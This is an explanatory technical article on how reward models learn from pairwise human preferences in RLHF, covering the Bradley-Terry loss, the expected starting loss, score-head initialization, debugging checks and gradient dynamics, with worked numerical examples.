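# How reward models learn from pairwise human preferences in early training

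## What a reward model is and how it is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, and they aim to make it score the preferred kind of response higher. This training is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a language model so that people find its answers more useful. The language model writes many answers, the trained reward model scores them in place of a human judge, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to filter data.

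Early training matters because reward model training often stops there. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the most common practice as a single pass over the data, which uses each labelled pair once.

### Why people compare responses

People are often asked which of two answers is better because they are inconsistent when they give marks out of ten, even though marks would seem to yield more information. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments with text that people also struggled to make fine distinctions consistently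 when they had to give a number.

Comparisons could still lose information that numerical scores contain. Christiano and colleagues tested this with labels that a program computed from each task's real reward, which ruled out human inconsistency. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another to predict the total reward of a clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict directly. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. So comparisons did well even against perfectly consistent scores, at least on these tasks.

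Each training example consists of a prompt, the response a labeller chose and the response they rejected. For example, given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?", a labeller might choose "About six minutes in boiling water, then put it straight into cold water" over "Eggs are popular all over the world, and people cook them in many ways." The training data does not include the labeller's reason for the choice.

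Some labellers grade how strongly they prefer one response to another, but Lambert describes the usual practice as keeping only the direction of the preference. Meta made an exception for Llama 2, subtracting a term from the score gap that depended on the strength of the preference. It dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

### From language model to score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each token in a text, the network computes an internal vector, a long list of numbers. Its output layer then uses that vector to estimate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

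A reward model keeps the network, now called the backbone, and swaps the output layer for a much smaller one, the score head. If h is the vector that comes out of the backbone, the score is

score = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number, the bias. The sizes are very unequal. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time, with 774 million parameters and vectors of 1,280 numbers. A linear score head on that backbone needs only 1,280 weights and perhaps a bias, where the old output layer had to cover 50,257 tokens.

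The vector h normally comes from the last token of the response. These language models process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, and only the last position can take in the whole prompt and response. Lambert's example code uses the last real token, ignoring the padding added to make texts in a group the same length. This token is often a special end-of-text marker. The same network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, each together with the prompt, and the two scores are combined only in the loss.

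The choice of starting language model varies. Ziegler and colleagues added a randomly initialized score head to the language model they were about to improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also used a random head, but its backbone had already been trained on human-written summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) similarly started from a model already trained on answers written by its labellers. In each case, the backbone has learned a good deal about language before reward training begins, but the score head has not yet learned anything about preferences.

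### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise loss

The loss comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Every item has a positive strength. If item A has strength a and item B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write a = e^s and b = e^t, where s and t are the scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^s gives

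P(A beats B) = e^s / (e^s + e^t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Let A be the chosen response and B the rejected one. Then s − t is the score gap d, and

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(d)

Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. The gap d is the natural logarithm of the odds, so d = 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 on the chosen response. Real labellers may not choose according to this formula, and if they don't, the ranking a network learns from them needs a separate justification.

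To get from the formula to a loss, one applies maximum likelihood: find the parameters that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. Suppose there are N pairs, with gaps d₁ to dₙ, and treat the labels as independent of one another. The probability of the whole set of labels is the product

σ(d₁) × σ(d₂) × … × σ(dₙ)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best parameters where they were. A minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by N gives an average per pair. What remains is the average of −ln σ(d), and

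−ln σ(d) = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d))) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

This is the pairwise loss. Papers write it in either form, and the two are identical.

Lambert warns that the loss takes the logarithm of each probability before averaging. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the observed preference in one pair and 0.1 in another. Its average probability is 0.5, the same as for a model that gives both pairs even odds. But its pairwise loss is 1.20, against 0.69 for the even-odds model, because the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

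| Score gap d | P(chosen beats rejected) | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The loss at d = 0 is ln 2, which is the chance level and the natural reference point for an untrained model. Raising d from −2 to 0 lowers a pair's loss by 1.43, while raising it from 2 to 4 lowers the loss by only 0.11, because the loss at d = 2 is already small.

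Reversing the label on a pair changes the gap d to −d, which raises the loss by exactly d when d is positive. A pair with a gap of 4 contributes 0.018 to the loss if the label is right and 4.018 if it is wrong. Christiano and colleagues allowed for wrong labels by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the pair. The probability then becomes 0.9 × σ(d) + 0.05, and no single pair can add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. The losses that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues give for language models don't include this allowance, so a wrong label on a pair with a large gap adds a loss roughly equal to the gap.

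### Only the gaps carry meaning

Suppose a model gives the two egg answers scores of 1.3 and 0.3. The gap is 1, the probability is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Now add 100 to both scores. The gap is still 1, because

(s + c) − (t + c) = s − t

for any constant c, and everything that depends on the gap stays put. A score of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and it cancels each time. A response with a score of 5 to one question is not thereby better than a response with a score of 2 to another; the pairwise loss never compares them.

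The bias b in the score head cancels in the same way, so the preference data cannot determine it. Developers set the zero point by hand before they use the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes the loss, because a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 and the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.881. The data therefore provide some information about the scale of the scores, though none about their position.

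### The vocabulary of training

Training repeats the same steps many times. The computer takes a batch, which is a small group of labelled pairs, scores both responses in each pair and calculates the average loss. It then calculates the gradient, which measures, for each parameter in the network, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Finally, it changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. One full pass over the training set is called an epoch.

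Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on summaries for one epoch, with 32 labelled comparisons per batch and a learning rate of 0.0000177. At that batch size, 60,000 comparisons give 1,875 updates, which is few for a network of 774 million parameters.

A large network can overfit, which means it memorises its training pairs without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Its training loss can therefore fall even if its predictions on new pairs don't improve. To detect overfitting, developers keep some labelled pairs out of training and check whether the loss on these held-out pairs falls too. Christiano and colleagues held out 1/e of their data, about 37%, for each network, and tuned a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

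A reward model can overfit within one epoch. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so a dataset can easily violate the derivation's assumption that pairs are independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfit in one pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

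Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the sign of d, so a pair with a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one with a gap of 4, whereas the loss differs greatly between them. Random guessing gives 50%. When people supply the labels, the highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because people disagree. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four of five groups of labellers reached 72.4% accuracy on the preferences of those four groups and 69.6% on those of the fifth.

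### From video clips to chatbots

Reward models were trained on human comparisons for simulated robots and video games before the method was applied to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips one to two seconds long, and scored each clip by adding up the predicted reward at each moment. Most of their simulated robotics tasks needed only 700 human comparisons, while the Atari games took 5,500. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2019, but their labellers chose the best of four texts, so they used a four-way version of the pairwise loss. Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs in 2020 and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summaries to instructions of all kinds, using rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. The result was InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI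 reused for ChatGPT with slight changes to the data collection. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a wider range of methods since then. Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Much of the new work is now on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preference reward models are still used alongside it: the final stage of the recipe for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combines checkable problems with general preference reward models, and Alibaba followed that recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models. Many developers now have a language model judge the pairs instead of paying people to do it.

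## The loss before the first update

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a score gap of zero on every pair, so its pairwise loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, and its ranking accuracy is 50%. Both numbers are the same for any dataset, whether the labels came from people, forum votes or another model. Developers can predict few other quantities in a training run this exactly, so checking the initial loss is an easy way to test the code.

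In practice most reward models start slightly above 0.693, because their score heads begin with random weights and give different responses different scores.

### What random scores do to the loss

Near d = 0 the pairwise loss is close to

ln(1 + e^(−d)) ≈ ln 2 − d/2 + d²/8

A random head favours the rejected response as often as the chosen one, so its gaps have a mean of zero and the term −d/2 averages out. The term d²/8 is positive whichever way the gap points, so it remains. If s is the standard deviation of the gaps, then

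expected loss ≈ ln 2 + s²/8

The loss rises because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, one pair with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of −1 have an average loss of 0.813. The numbers for normally distributed gaps are as follows.

| Standard deviation s | Expected loss | ln 2 + s²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.723 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.818 |
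| 2 | 1.07 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.82 |

The approximation is good up to about s = 1 but far too high by s = 3. Half the pairs have the wrong sign, and when the gaps are very large, each of those pairs adds roughly the size of its gap to the total loss. The expected loss therefore grows as about 0.4s, so a standard deviation of 10 gives a loss of about 4.

Accuracy stays near 50% throughout. It depends only on the signs of the gaps, so doubling every weight in the head doubles every gap but leaves accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every gap, which turns an accuracy of 54% into 46%. A random draw is equally likely to produce either head, so the expected accuracy is exactly 50%.

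A single random draw of the head can give an accuracy slightly above or below 50%, because the same weights score every pair. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a median length of 32 tokens for the chosen summaries and 30 for the rejected ones in the human comparisons of Reddit summaries released by Stiennon and colleagues. If the representation carries some information about length, a random head will slightly favor longer or shorter summaries. If the gaps between chosen and rejected scores then have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.45, the accuracy is about 54% and the loss is about 0.693, compared with 0.718 if the mean were zero.

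### How the score head sets the size of the gaps

If the backbone produces the vector h₁ for the chosen response and h₂ for the rejected one, and the head has weights w, the gap is

d = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Suppose a program draws each of the n weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Over repeated draws, the gap on a given pair has standard deviation

s = τ × q × √n

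where q is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two vectors in a single component.

Setting every weight to zero makes s zero and the starting loss exactly 0.693, but it also keeps the first update from reaching the backbone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists zeros as a common choice for a value head, a similar one-number output that the later reinforcement learning stage uses to predict reward. It argues that large initial values make that stage unstable. This applies only partly to reward models, because a large value common to both responses cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In OpenAI's code for the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the value head started at zero, while the reward model's score head started with random weights and a bias of zero, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023).

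Another option is to give the new weights a small fixed standard deviation, such as the default of 0.02 in one model configuration that Hugging Face documents. The gaps then grow with the width of the representation. At GPT-2's width of 1,280, s is 0.72q, and at a width of 4,096 it is 1.28q.

Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. instead scaled the weights by width, using a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). The √n in the formula for s then cancels almost exactly, leaving s ≈ q at any width. At n = 2,499 this rule also gives 0.02, so models of roughly that width start at almost the same loss under either choice.

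The published formulas for the width-scaled head differ because one gives the variance and the other gives the standard deviation. Stiennon and colleagues print N(0, 1/(n + 1)). Huang and colleagues, who checked the released code, print N(0, 1/√(n + 1)) and call the original a typo, and Hugging Face does the same. The second entry in this notation is conventionally the variance. Weights with a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1) have a variance of 1/(n + 1), so the formula of Stiennon and colleagues is right under the usual convention.

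Copying either formula with the wrong convention produces a very different head. The table below uses a width of 2,048, as in the smaller model in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, and assumes q = 0.45. That value would be right if the components had a typical size of 1 and the two vectors had a correlation of 0.9, but real backbones will differ.

| Score head | Standard deviation of weights | s | Expected loss |
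|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1/(n + 1) misread as a standard deviation | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| Fixed at 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.713 |
| Width-scaled, as in the code | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.718 |
| 1/√(n + 1) misread as a variance | 0.149 | 3.0 | 1.40 |

Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores before training as well as after it, according to Hugging Face's examination of their code. This removed the effect of the weights' initial size on the starting loss. The code scored a sample of responses from the original language model, then rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Any initial scale therefore cancels, though an all-zero head would cause a division by zero. If the scores of two responses to the same prompt were independent, the standard deviation of the gap between them, s, would be √2 and the pairwise loss would start at 0.90.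 The true s is probably smaller, because part of each score reflects the prompt and cancels in the gap.

Stiennon and colleagues found that the score head's random starting values and the order of the data both affected the finished reward model, so they tried between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the model that did best on held-out human labels.

### Starting values for other losses

When a labeller picks the best of K responses, a model that scores them all equally gives each one a probability of 1/K, so the loss starts at ln K. For the four-way choices of Ziegler and colleagues, that is ln 4 = 1.386, with an accuracy of 25%. (Their paper omits the minus sign from the formula, so the printed quantity would start at −1.386.) With normalised scores, their loss would have started higher, at up to about 1.7 if the four scores were independent and normally distributed.

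Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers several responses at once, but they split each ranking into pairs and averaged the pairwise losses, so the loss starts at ln 2. If the code instead sums the losses for the six pairs from a ranking of four, the loss starts at 6 ln 2, or about 4.159.

Llama 2's loss subtracts a margin m from the gap, so that the model has to separate the responses by more than m to reach a low loss. At d = 0 the loss is

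−ln σ(0 − m) = ln(1 + e^m)

which is 1.313 for m = 1. If the margin varies between pairs, the start is the average of this expression over the pairs. Half the pairs with m = 0 and half with m = 2 give 1.410, even though the average margin is still 1. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used open-source training library, describes how to turn the margin on by adding a column of that name to the dataset. A leftover column can therefore change the starting loss without any change to the training script.

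Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain by weighting the loss for the observed preference by 1 − ε and the loss for the reverse preference by ε. At d = 0 both losses are ln 2, so the weighted average is ln 2 for every ε. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which doesn't change the initial loss either, because the predicted probability is still 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5.

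Some training runs add a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. The version in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which is off by default, squares the sum of the two scores in a pair and multiplies it by a coefficient, 0.01 in the example. With a zero head, the penalty is zero. If both responses score 5, the penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1, and the logged loss is 1.693 even though the gap is zero.

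### Finding the cause of a wrong start

The loss has to be measured before any update, because training logs often average it over the first several updates, by which time the model may have learned something. The measurement also needs enough pairs. When s is small, the loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of about s/2, so an average over N pairs has a standard error of about s/(2√N). With s = 0.45, that is 0.028 for the batches of 64 pairs that Stiennon et al. and Huang et al. used, and 0.007 for 1,000 pairs. A loss of 0.68 or 0.75 on a first batch of 64 is therefore no cause for concern.

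Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be off for the measurement. It adds noise to the scores, so even two copies of the same text can receive different ones. Huang and colleagues disabled it throughout reward model training, as did Ziegler and colleagues.

Temporarily setting the score head, including any bias, to zero helps distinguish a fault in the loss from a fault in the scores. Every score and gap is then zero, whatever the data contain, so the loss must equal the constant for its type (ln 2, ln K or the margin value). Any other number means that the code computes a different loss from the intended one. The test is useful because different faults can produce similar starting losses. A starting loss of about 1.39 could come from a four-way loss, from adding two pairwise losses together, or from an ordinary pairwise loss with s = 3. Zeroing the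 head lowers it to 0.693 only in the last case.

A reward head with all its weights set to zero should give a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. If it does, but the real head starts with a much higher loss and accuracy near 50%, the real head's scores are too large. Dividing its weights by ten also divides s, the standard deviation of the score differences, by ten. If s was 3, the expected loss falls from 1.39 to 0.70. If the loss is high and accuracy is far below 50%, someone may have reversed the chosen and rejected columns for a model that already ranks responses well.

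An initial loss of exactly 0.693 with a random head can also be a bad sign, because it suggests that both responses in a pair have the same representation. Careless truncation can cause this. In the data that Huang and colleagues used, a post could fill 512 tokens before the summary began. Cutting the combined text at 512 tokens would remove both summaries from such a pair, and the model would score the same post twice. Their code avoided this by dropping the last paragraph of a long post and leaving the summary intact.

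A starting loss clearly below 0.693 (ln 2) needs careful interpretation, because a new random head has no information about which text was chosen. Suppose every chosen text ends with a stray marker that shifts its score by the same amount. A head that happens to give the marker a positive score might rate the chosen text 1 point higher in every pair, for a loss of 0.313 and an accuracy of 100%. Reversing that head's signs would give a loss of 1.313 and an accuracy of 0%. Averaged over random heads, the loss can never be below ln 2, even if the text reveals which side was chosen. Drawing ten new heads is therefore a useful test. A strong systematic difference between the sides makes the accuracy swing widely in both directions, while small real differences, such as two tokens of length, should move it much less.

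The likely causes of a low initial loss are a label that has leaked into the texts, code that formats or pads the two sides differently, and a model that has already trained on preferences and kept its score head. Shuffling the labels helps tell them apart. The developer swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, before any formatting, and measures the loss again without training. If the low loss came from the texts themselves, it disappears, because each gap is now as likely to be −d as d and the expected loss is at least ln 2. If the loss stays low, the code handles the two columns differently.

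Putting the same response in both columns checks whether the code scores both sides the same way, since every gap should then be zero. Harmless numerical differences are tiny. Huang and colleagues found that padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of their largest model by only 0.0005, which would change the loss by less than 0.0003. Reading the score at the wrong token changes it far more in a trained model. In one of their examples, the score was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 at the question mark just before it and −1.83 at the word before that. Code that reads one side at the end marker and the other a token or two earlier creates a gap unrelated to quality. This can happen when the end marker doubles as the padding token, a common shortcut with GPT-2, which has no padding token.

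If shuffling removes the low loss, the remaining explanations are a leak and earlier preference training. Testing the model on pairs from another source can distinguish the two. A model that has learned preferences should still rank more than half of those pairs correctly if their labellers had similar preferences, but a head that happened to favour a leaked marker should fall to about 50%. Replacing a trained head with a random one also removes the model's initial advantage on average, even if the backbone still represents what it learned.

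## What one gradient update changes

A pair's contribution to an update depends on how wrong the model is about the pair and on how easily the parameters can change its score gap. Differentiating the pairwise loss with respect to the gap d gives the first of these:

−e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d) − 1

The gap depends on the network's parameters, so by the chain rule

gradient of the loss = (σ(d) − 1) × gradient of the gap

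The error factor, σ(d) − 1, is the negative of the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, so it lies between −1 and 0. The gradients of the gap and the loss each have one entry per parameter. Because the error factor is negative and training subtracts the gradient of the loss, each pair's contribution raises its own gap.

A pair with a gap d of −2 has an error factor of −0.88, and a pair with a gap of 2 has a factor of −0.12, so the misranked pair gets about seven times as much weight. A model with a zero head starts with d = 0 for every pair, which makes every error factor −1/2. Its first update therefore weights all pairs equally, whether the label is right or wrong and whether the choice was obvious or close.

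Variants of the loss change this factor. At the start, it is −0.73 with a margin of 1 and −0.4 with label smoothing of ε = 0.1. Label smoothing also reverses its sign once the gap passes about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which makes the starting factor −0.45 and weakens the updates from badly misranked pairs. At a gap of −4, the factor is −0.24 instead of −0.98.

### The first steps of a linear head

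Suppose the backbone stays fixed and only the score head learns. The gap is d = w · x, where x = h₁ − h₂ is the chosen response's representation minus the rejected one's. The gradient of the gap with respect to w is just x, so with learning rate η each update is

w ← w + η × average of (1 − σ(d)) x

If w starts at zero, every 1 − σ(d) is 1/2, and the first step gives

w = (η/2) × average of x

After one update, a reward head initialized at zero points in the direction of the average difference between chosen and rejected representations. A head initialized with small random weights adds almost the same vector to those weights, because the error factors are still close to −1/2.

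This made-up example has three pairs and a representation with only two components, length and correctness. The labeller always prefers the more correct response. In pairs 1 and 2, the chosen response is also 3 units longer, so x = (3, 1). In pair 3, the chosen response is 1 unit shorter, so x = (−1, 1). The head starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.6.

The average difference is (5/3, 1), and multiplying by 0.3 gives weights of (0.5, 0.3). Pairs 1 and 2 now each have a gap of 3 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, while pair 3 has a gap of −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The average loss has almost halved, but the model ranks pair 3 wrongly, and that pair's loss has risen from 0.693 to 0.798.

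At the second step the error factors are no longer equal. They are −0.142 for pairs 1 and 2 and −0.550 for pair 3, so the change in the weights is

0.6 × (1/3) × [2 × 0.142 × (3, 1) + 0.550 × (−1, 1)] = (0.06, 0.17)

The weight on correctness grows almost three times as much as the weight on length. At the third step it grows seven times as much, and the reward difference for pair 3 just crosses zero.

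| After step | Weights (length, correctness) | Gap, pairs 1 and 2 | Gap, pair 3 | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.30) | 1.80 | −0.20 | 0.37 | 67% |
| 2 | (0.56, 0.47) | 2.15 | −0.09 | 0.32 | 67% |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.61) | 2.36 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 100% |

Most of the fall in the loss came at the first step, when the head relied mainly on length. If training went on, the length weight would peak at about 0.59 after step 4 and then start to fall. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a known result about logistic regression to find where such a head ends up. If the representations stay fixed, some head can rank every training pair correctly, and the learning rate is small enough, then the head's direction converges to that of the shortest vector that gives every training pair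 a gap of at least 1. In this example that vector is (0, 1), so with enough steps the head moves from relying mainly on length toward relying on correctness alone, even though the data and the loss function stay the same.

### One pair over many updates

With a single pair and very small steps, the growth of the gap has an exact solution. Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps, and let k be the squared length of the gap's gradient. The constant k measures how sensitive the gap is to the parameters. The parameters move along the gap's gradient at a rate of 1 − σ(d), so the gap grows at the rate

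k × (1 − σ(d)) = k / (1 + e^d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^d and integrating from d = 0 at t = 0 gives

d + e^d = 1 + kt

| kt | Gap d | P(chosen beats rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

While d is small, e^d is about 1 + d and the solution is close to d = kt/2, so the gap grows linearly with training time. Once e^d dominates, d is close to ln(kt). The gap then keeps growing without limit, which matters for long training runs, but each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to it.

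A pair that starts misranked follows the same curve from an earlier point. A gap that starts at −2 reaches zero at kt = 2.86, but would take until kt = 4 if the error factor stayed at −1/2.

For a linear head on a fixed backbone, k is exactly the squared distance between the two representations. It is 10 for pair 1 of the example and 2 for pair 3, so pair 3 would need five times as long to reach the same gap, even if it were the only pair in the data. In a full network, k changes as the backbone learns, so the formula applies only while k stays roughly constant.

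### How an update on one pair moves another

Pair 3 went the wrong way at first because the updates from pairs 1 and 2 changed its gap too. For a small step on pair 1 alone, the change in the gap of some other pair, say pair 3, is

change in d₃ ≈ η × (1 − σ(d₁)) × K₁₃

where K₁₃ is the dot product of the two gaps' gradients. The table of all these dot products is the tangent kernel. A positive entry means that raising one pair's gap also raises the other's, a negative entry means that it lowers it, and a zero means that the two pairs don't affect each other to first order.

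For a linear head the entry is simply the dot product of the two difference vectors, and the formula is exact. In the example, pairs 1 and 2 have an entry of 10 with themselves and with each other. Pair 3 has an entry of 2 with itself and of −3 + 1 = −2 with each of the others. At the first step every pair contributes 0.6 × (1/3) × (1/2) = 0.1 times its entry:

change in d₁ = 0.1 × (10 + 10 − 2) = 1.8

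change in d₃ = 0.1 × (2 − 2 − 2) = −0.2

At the first step, the two similar pairs together lowered pair 3's gap by more than pair 3's own contribution raised it. At the second step, their error factors had shrunk, so together they lowered the gap by only 0.11, while pair 3's own contribution raised it by 0.22.

The same formula covers pairs outside the training set, which receive contributions but make none. A reward model can therefore rank a new pair correctly only to the extent that its gap's gradient lines up with those of the training pairs. Razin and colleagues write this out for a single unseen response with representation h. If only the head learns, an update on one pair changes the score of that response by

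η × (1 − σ(d)) × h · (h₁ − h₂)

The score rises if h is more closely aligned with the representation of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The formula depends on the words of the responses only through their representations, so a paraphrase should gain about as much as the original if the backbone gives the two similar vectors.

A gradient update affects implicit reward models differently from standard reward models. An implicit reward model is a language model trained with direct preference optimisation, and its score for a response depends on how much more probable training has made that response. The change in this score after an update depends on dot products of hidden representations, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the exact tokens and can be negative. An update that raises the score of a chosen response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

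The researchers took statements from an existing dataset and wrote eight responses, four that agreed and four that disagreed. They always labeled the agreeing response as chosen, so no judge was involved. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters both as reward models and as implicit reward models, updating the backbone as well as the head. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

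That result strongly supports the formula in a very easy task. Training the backbone adds terms that depend on the architecture, and Razin and colleagues conclude from their experiments that these terms don't cancel the effect. The results were less clear when they trained on ordinary chat data from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. The reward models lost some accuracy on paraphrased and translated responses, though they held up better than the implicit reward models.

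### Representation distance

The length of the gap's gradient differs from pair to pair, so two pairs with the same error factor can have updates of very different sizes. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trace this to the distance between the two representations. For the head's weights the relation is exact:

size of gradient = (1 − σ(d)) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

In the three-pair example, the distances are 3.16 for pairs 1 and 2 and 1.41 for pair 3, so the first gradients have sizes 1.58 and 0.71.

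For the backbone, the paper derives only an upper bound on the gradient's size, (1 − σ(d)) × ‖w‖ × L × ‖h₁ − h₂‖. The bound assumes that when two texts have nearby representations, a change in the parameters moves both representations in nearly the same way. L limits how much the two movements can differ, relative to the distance between the representations. The gradient could still be small for a distant pair, so it has to be measured.

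Xie and colleagues therefore grouped preference pairs with almost the same score gap, which holds the error factor nearly constant, and computed the gradient for each pair. Within every group, pairs with larger distances had larger gradients. The researchers also compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs for testing reward models. Pairs in the Reasoning category had the smallest average gradients and the smallest distances.

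Many of those pairs differ by a single decisive mistake. In one pair, both responses are a Go function that should return the largest prime factor of n. They are identical except that the rejected one checks whether n is prime instead of checking the candidate factor j. The backbone gives responses this similar very similar vectors, so the pair produces a weak update even if the model ranks the responses in the wrong order.

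However, a small distance may mean that two responses are near-duplicates, not that the pair is hard and valuable. The label may then be little more than noise, in which case a weak update is desirable. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it matters less in their data because they removed pairs with identical ratings.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

weight = μ / (‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε)

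where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and μ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The code treats the weight as a constant when it computes gradients, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the distances in the weight.

In the three-pair example, with μ at the mean distance of 2.58, NormBT's weights are 0.82 for pairs 1 and 2 and 1.82 for pair 3. The first step gives a head of (0.31, 0.35) instead of (0.5, 0.3). Pair 3 now has a gap of 0.04, so all three pairs are in the right order after one update instead of three. The ordinary pairwise loss is 0.39, slightly worse than the 0.37 after the plain update. If pair 3 had been mislabeled, NormBT would also have learned the wrong order faster.

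Under the plain loss, a pair's own contribution to its gap is proportional to the squared distance, because distance is a factor in both the size of the step and how far that step moves the gap. NormBT removes only the first factor, so gaps still grow at different rates.

Xie and colleagues trained two small models on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Unified-Feedback and Skywork. Unified-Feedback merges several open-source preference datasets. The researchers describe the pairs in both as mostly human-annotated or carefully curated, so the labels don't come from one uniform group of people. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, first for the plain pairwise loss and then for NormBT.

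| Backbone and training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 95.3 → 95.8 | 40.4 → 39.8 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 75.4 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 95.5 → 96.9 | 49.9 → 49.8 | 81.7 → 84.2 | 71.7 → 76.9 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 81.3 → 83.8 | 73.4 → 73.5 | 82.4 → 82.5 | 77.5 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 86.0 → 83.8 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 89.9 → 88.8 | 67.1 → 74.6 |

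Reasoning scores rose by 3 to 8 points in all four settings. Chat-Hard scores barely changed, and on Unified-Feedback they stayed at or below 50%, so larger updates for close pairs did not address what makes that category hard. With Llama on Skywork, Chat and Safety scores fell. A repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs showed a gain of 5.2 ± 2.1 points on Reasoning and no clear change on Safety.

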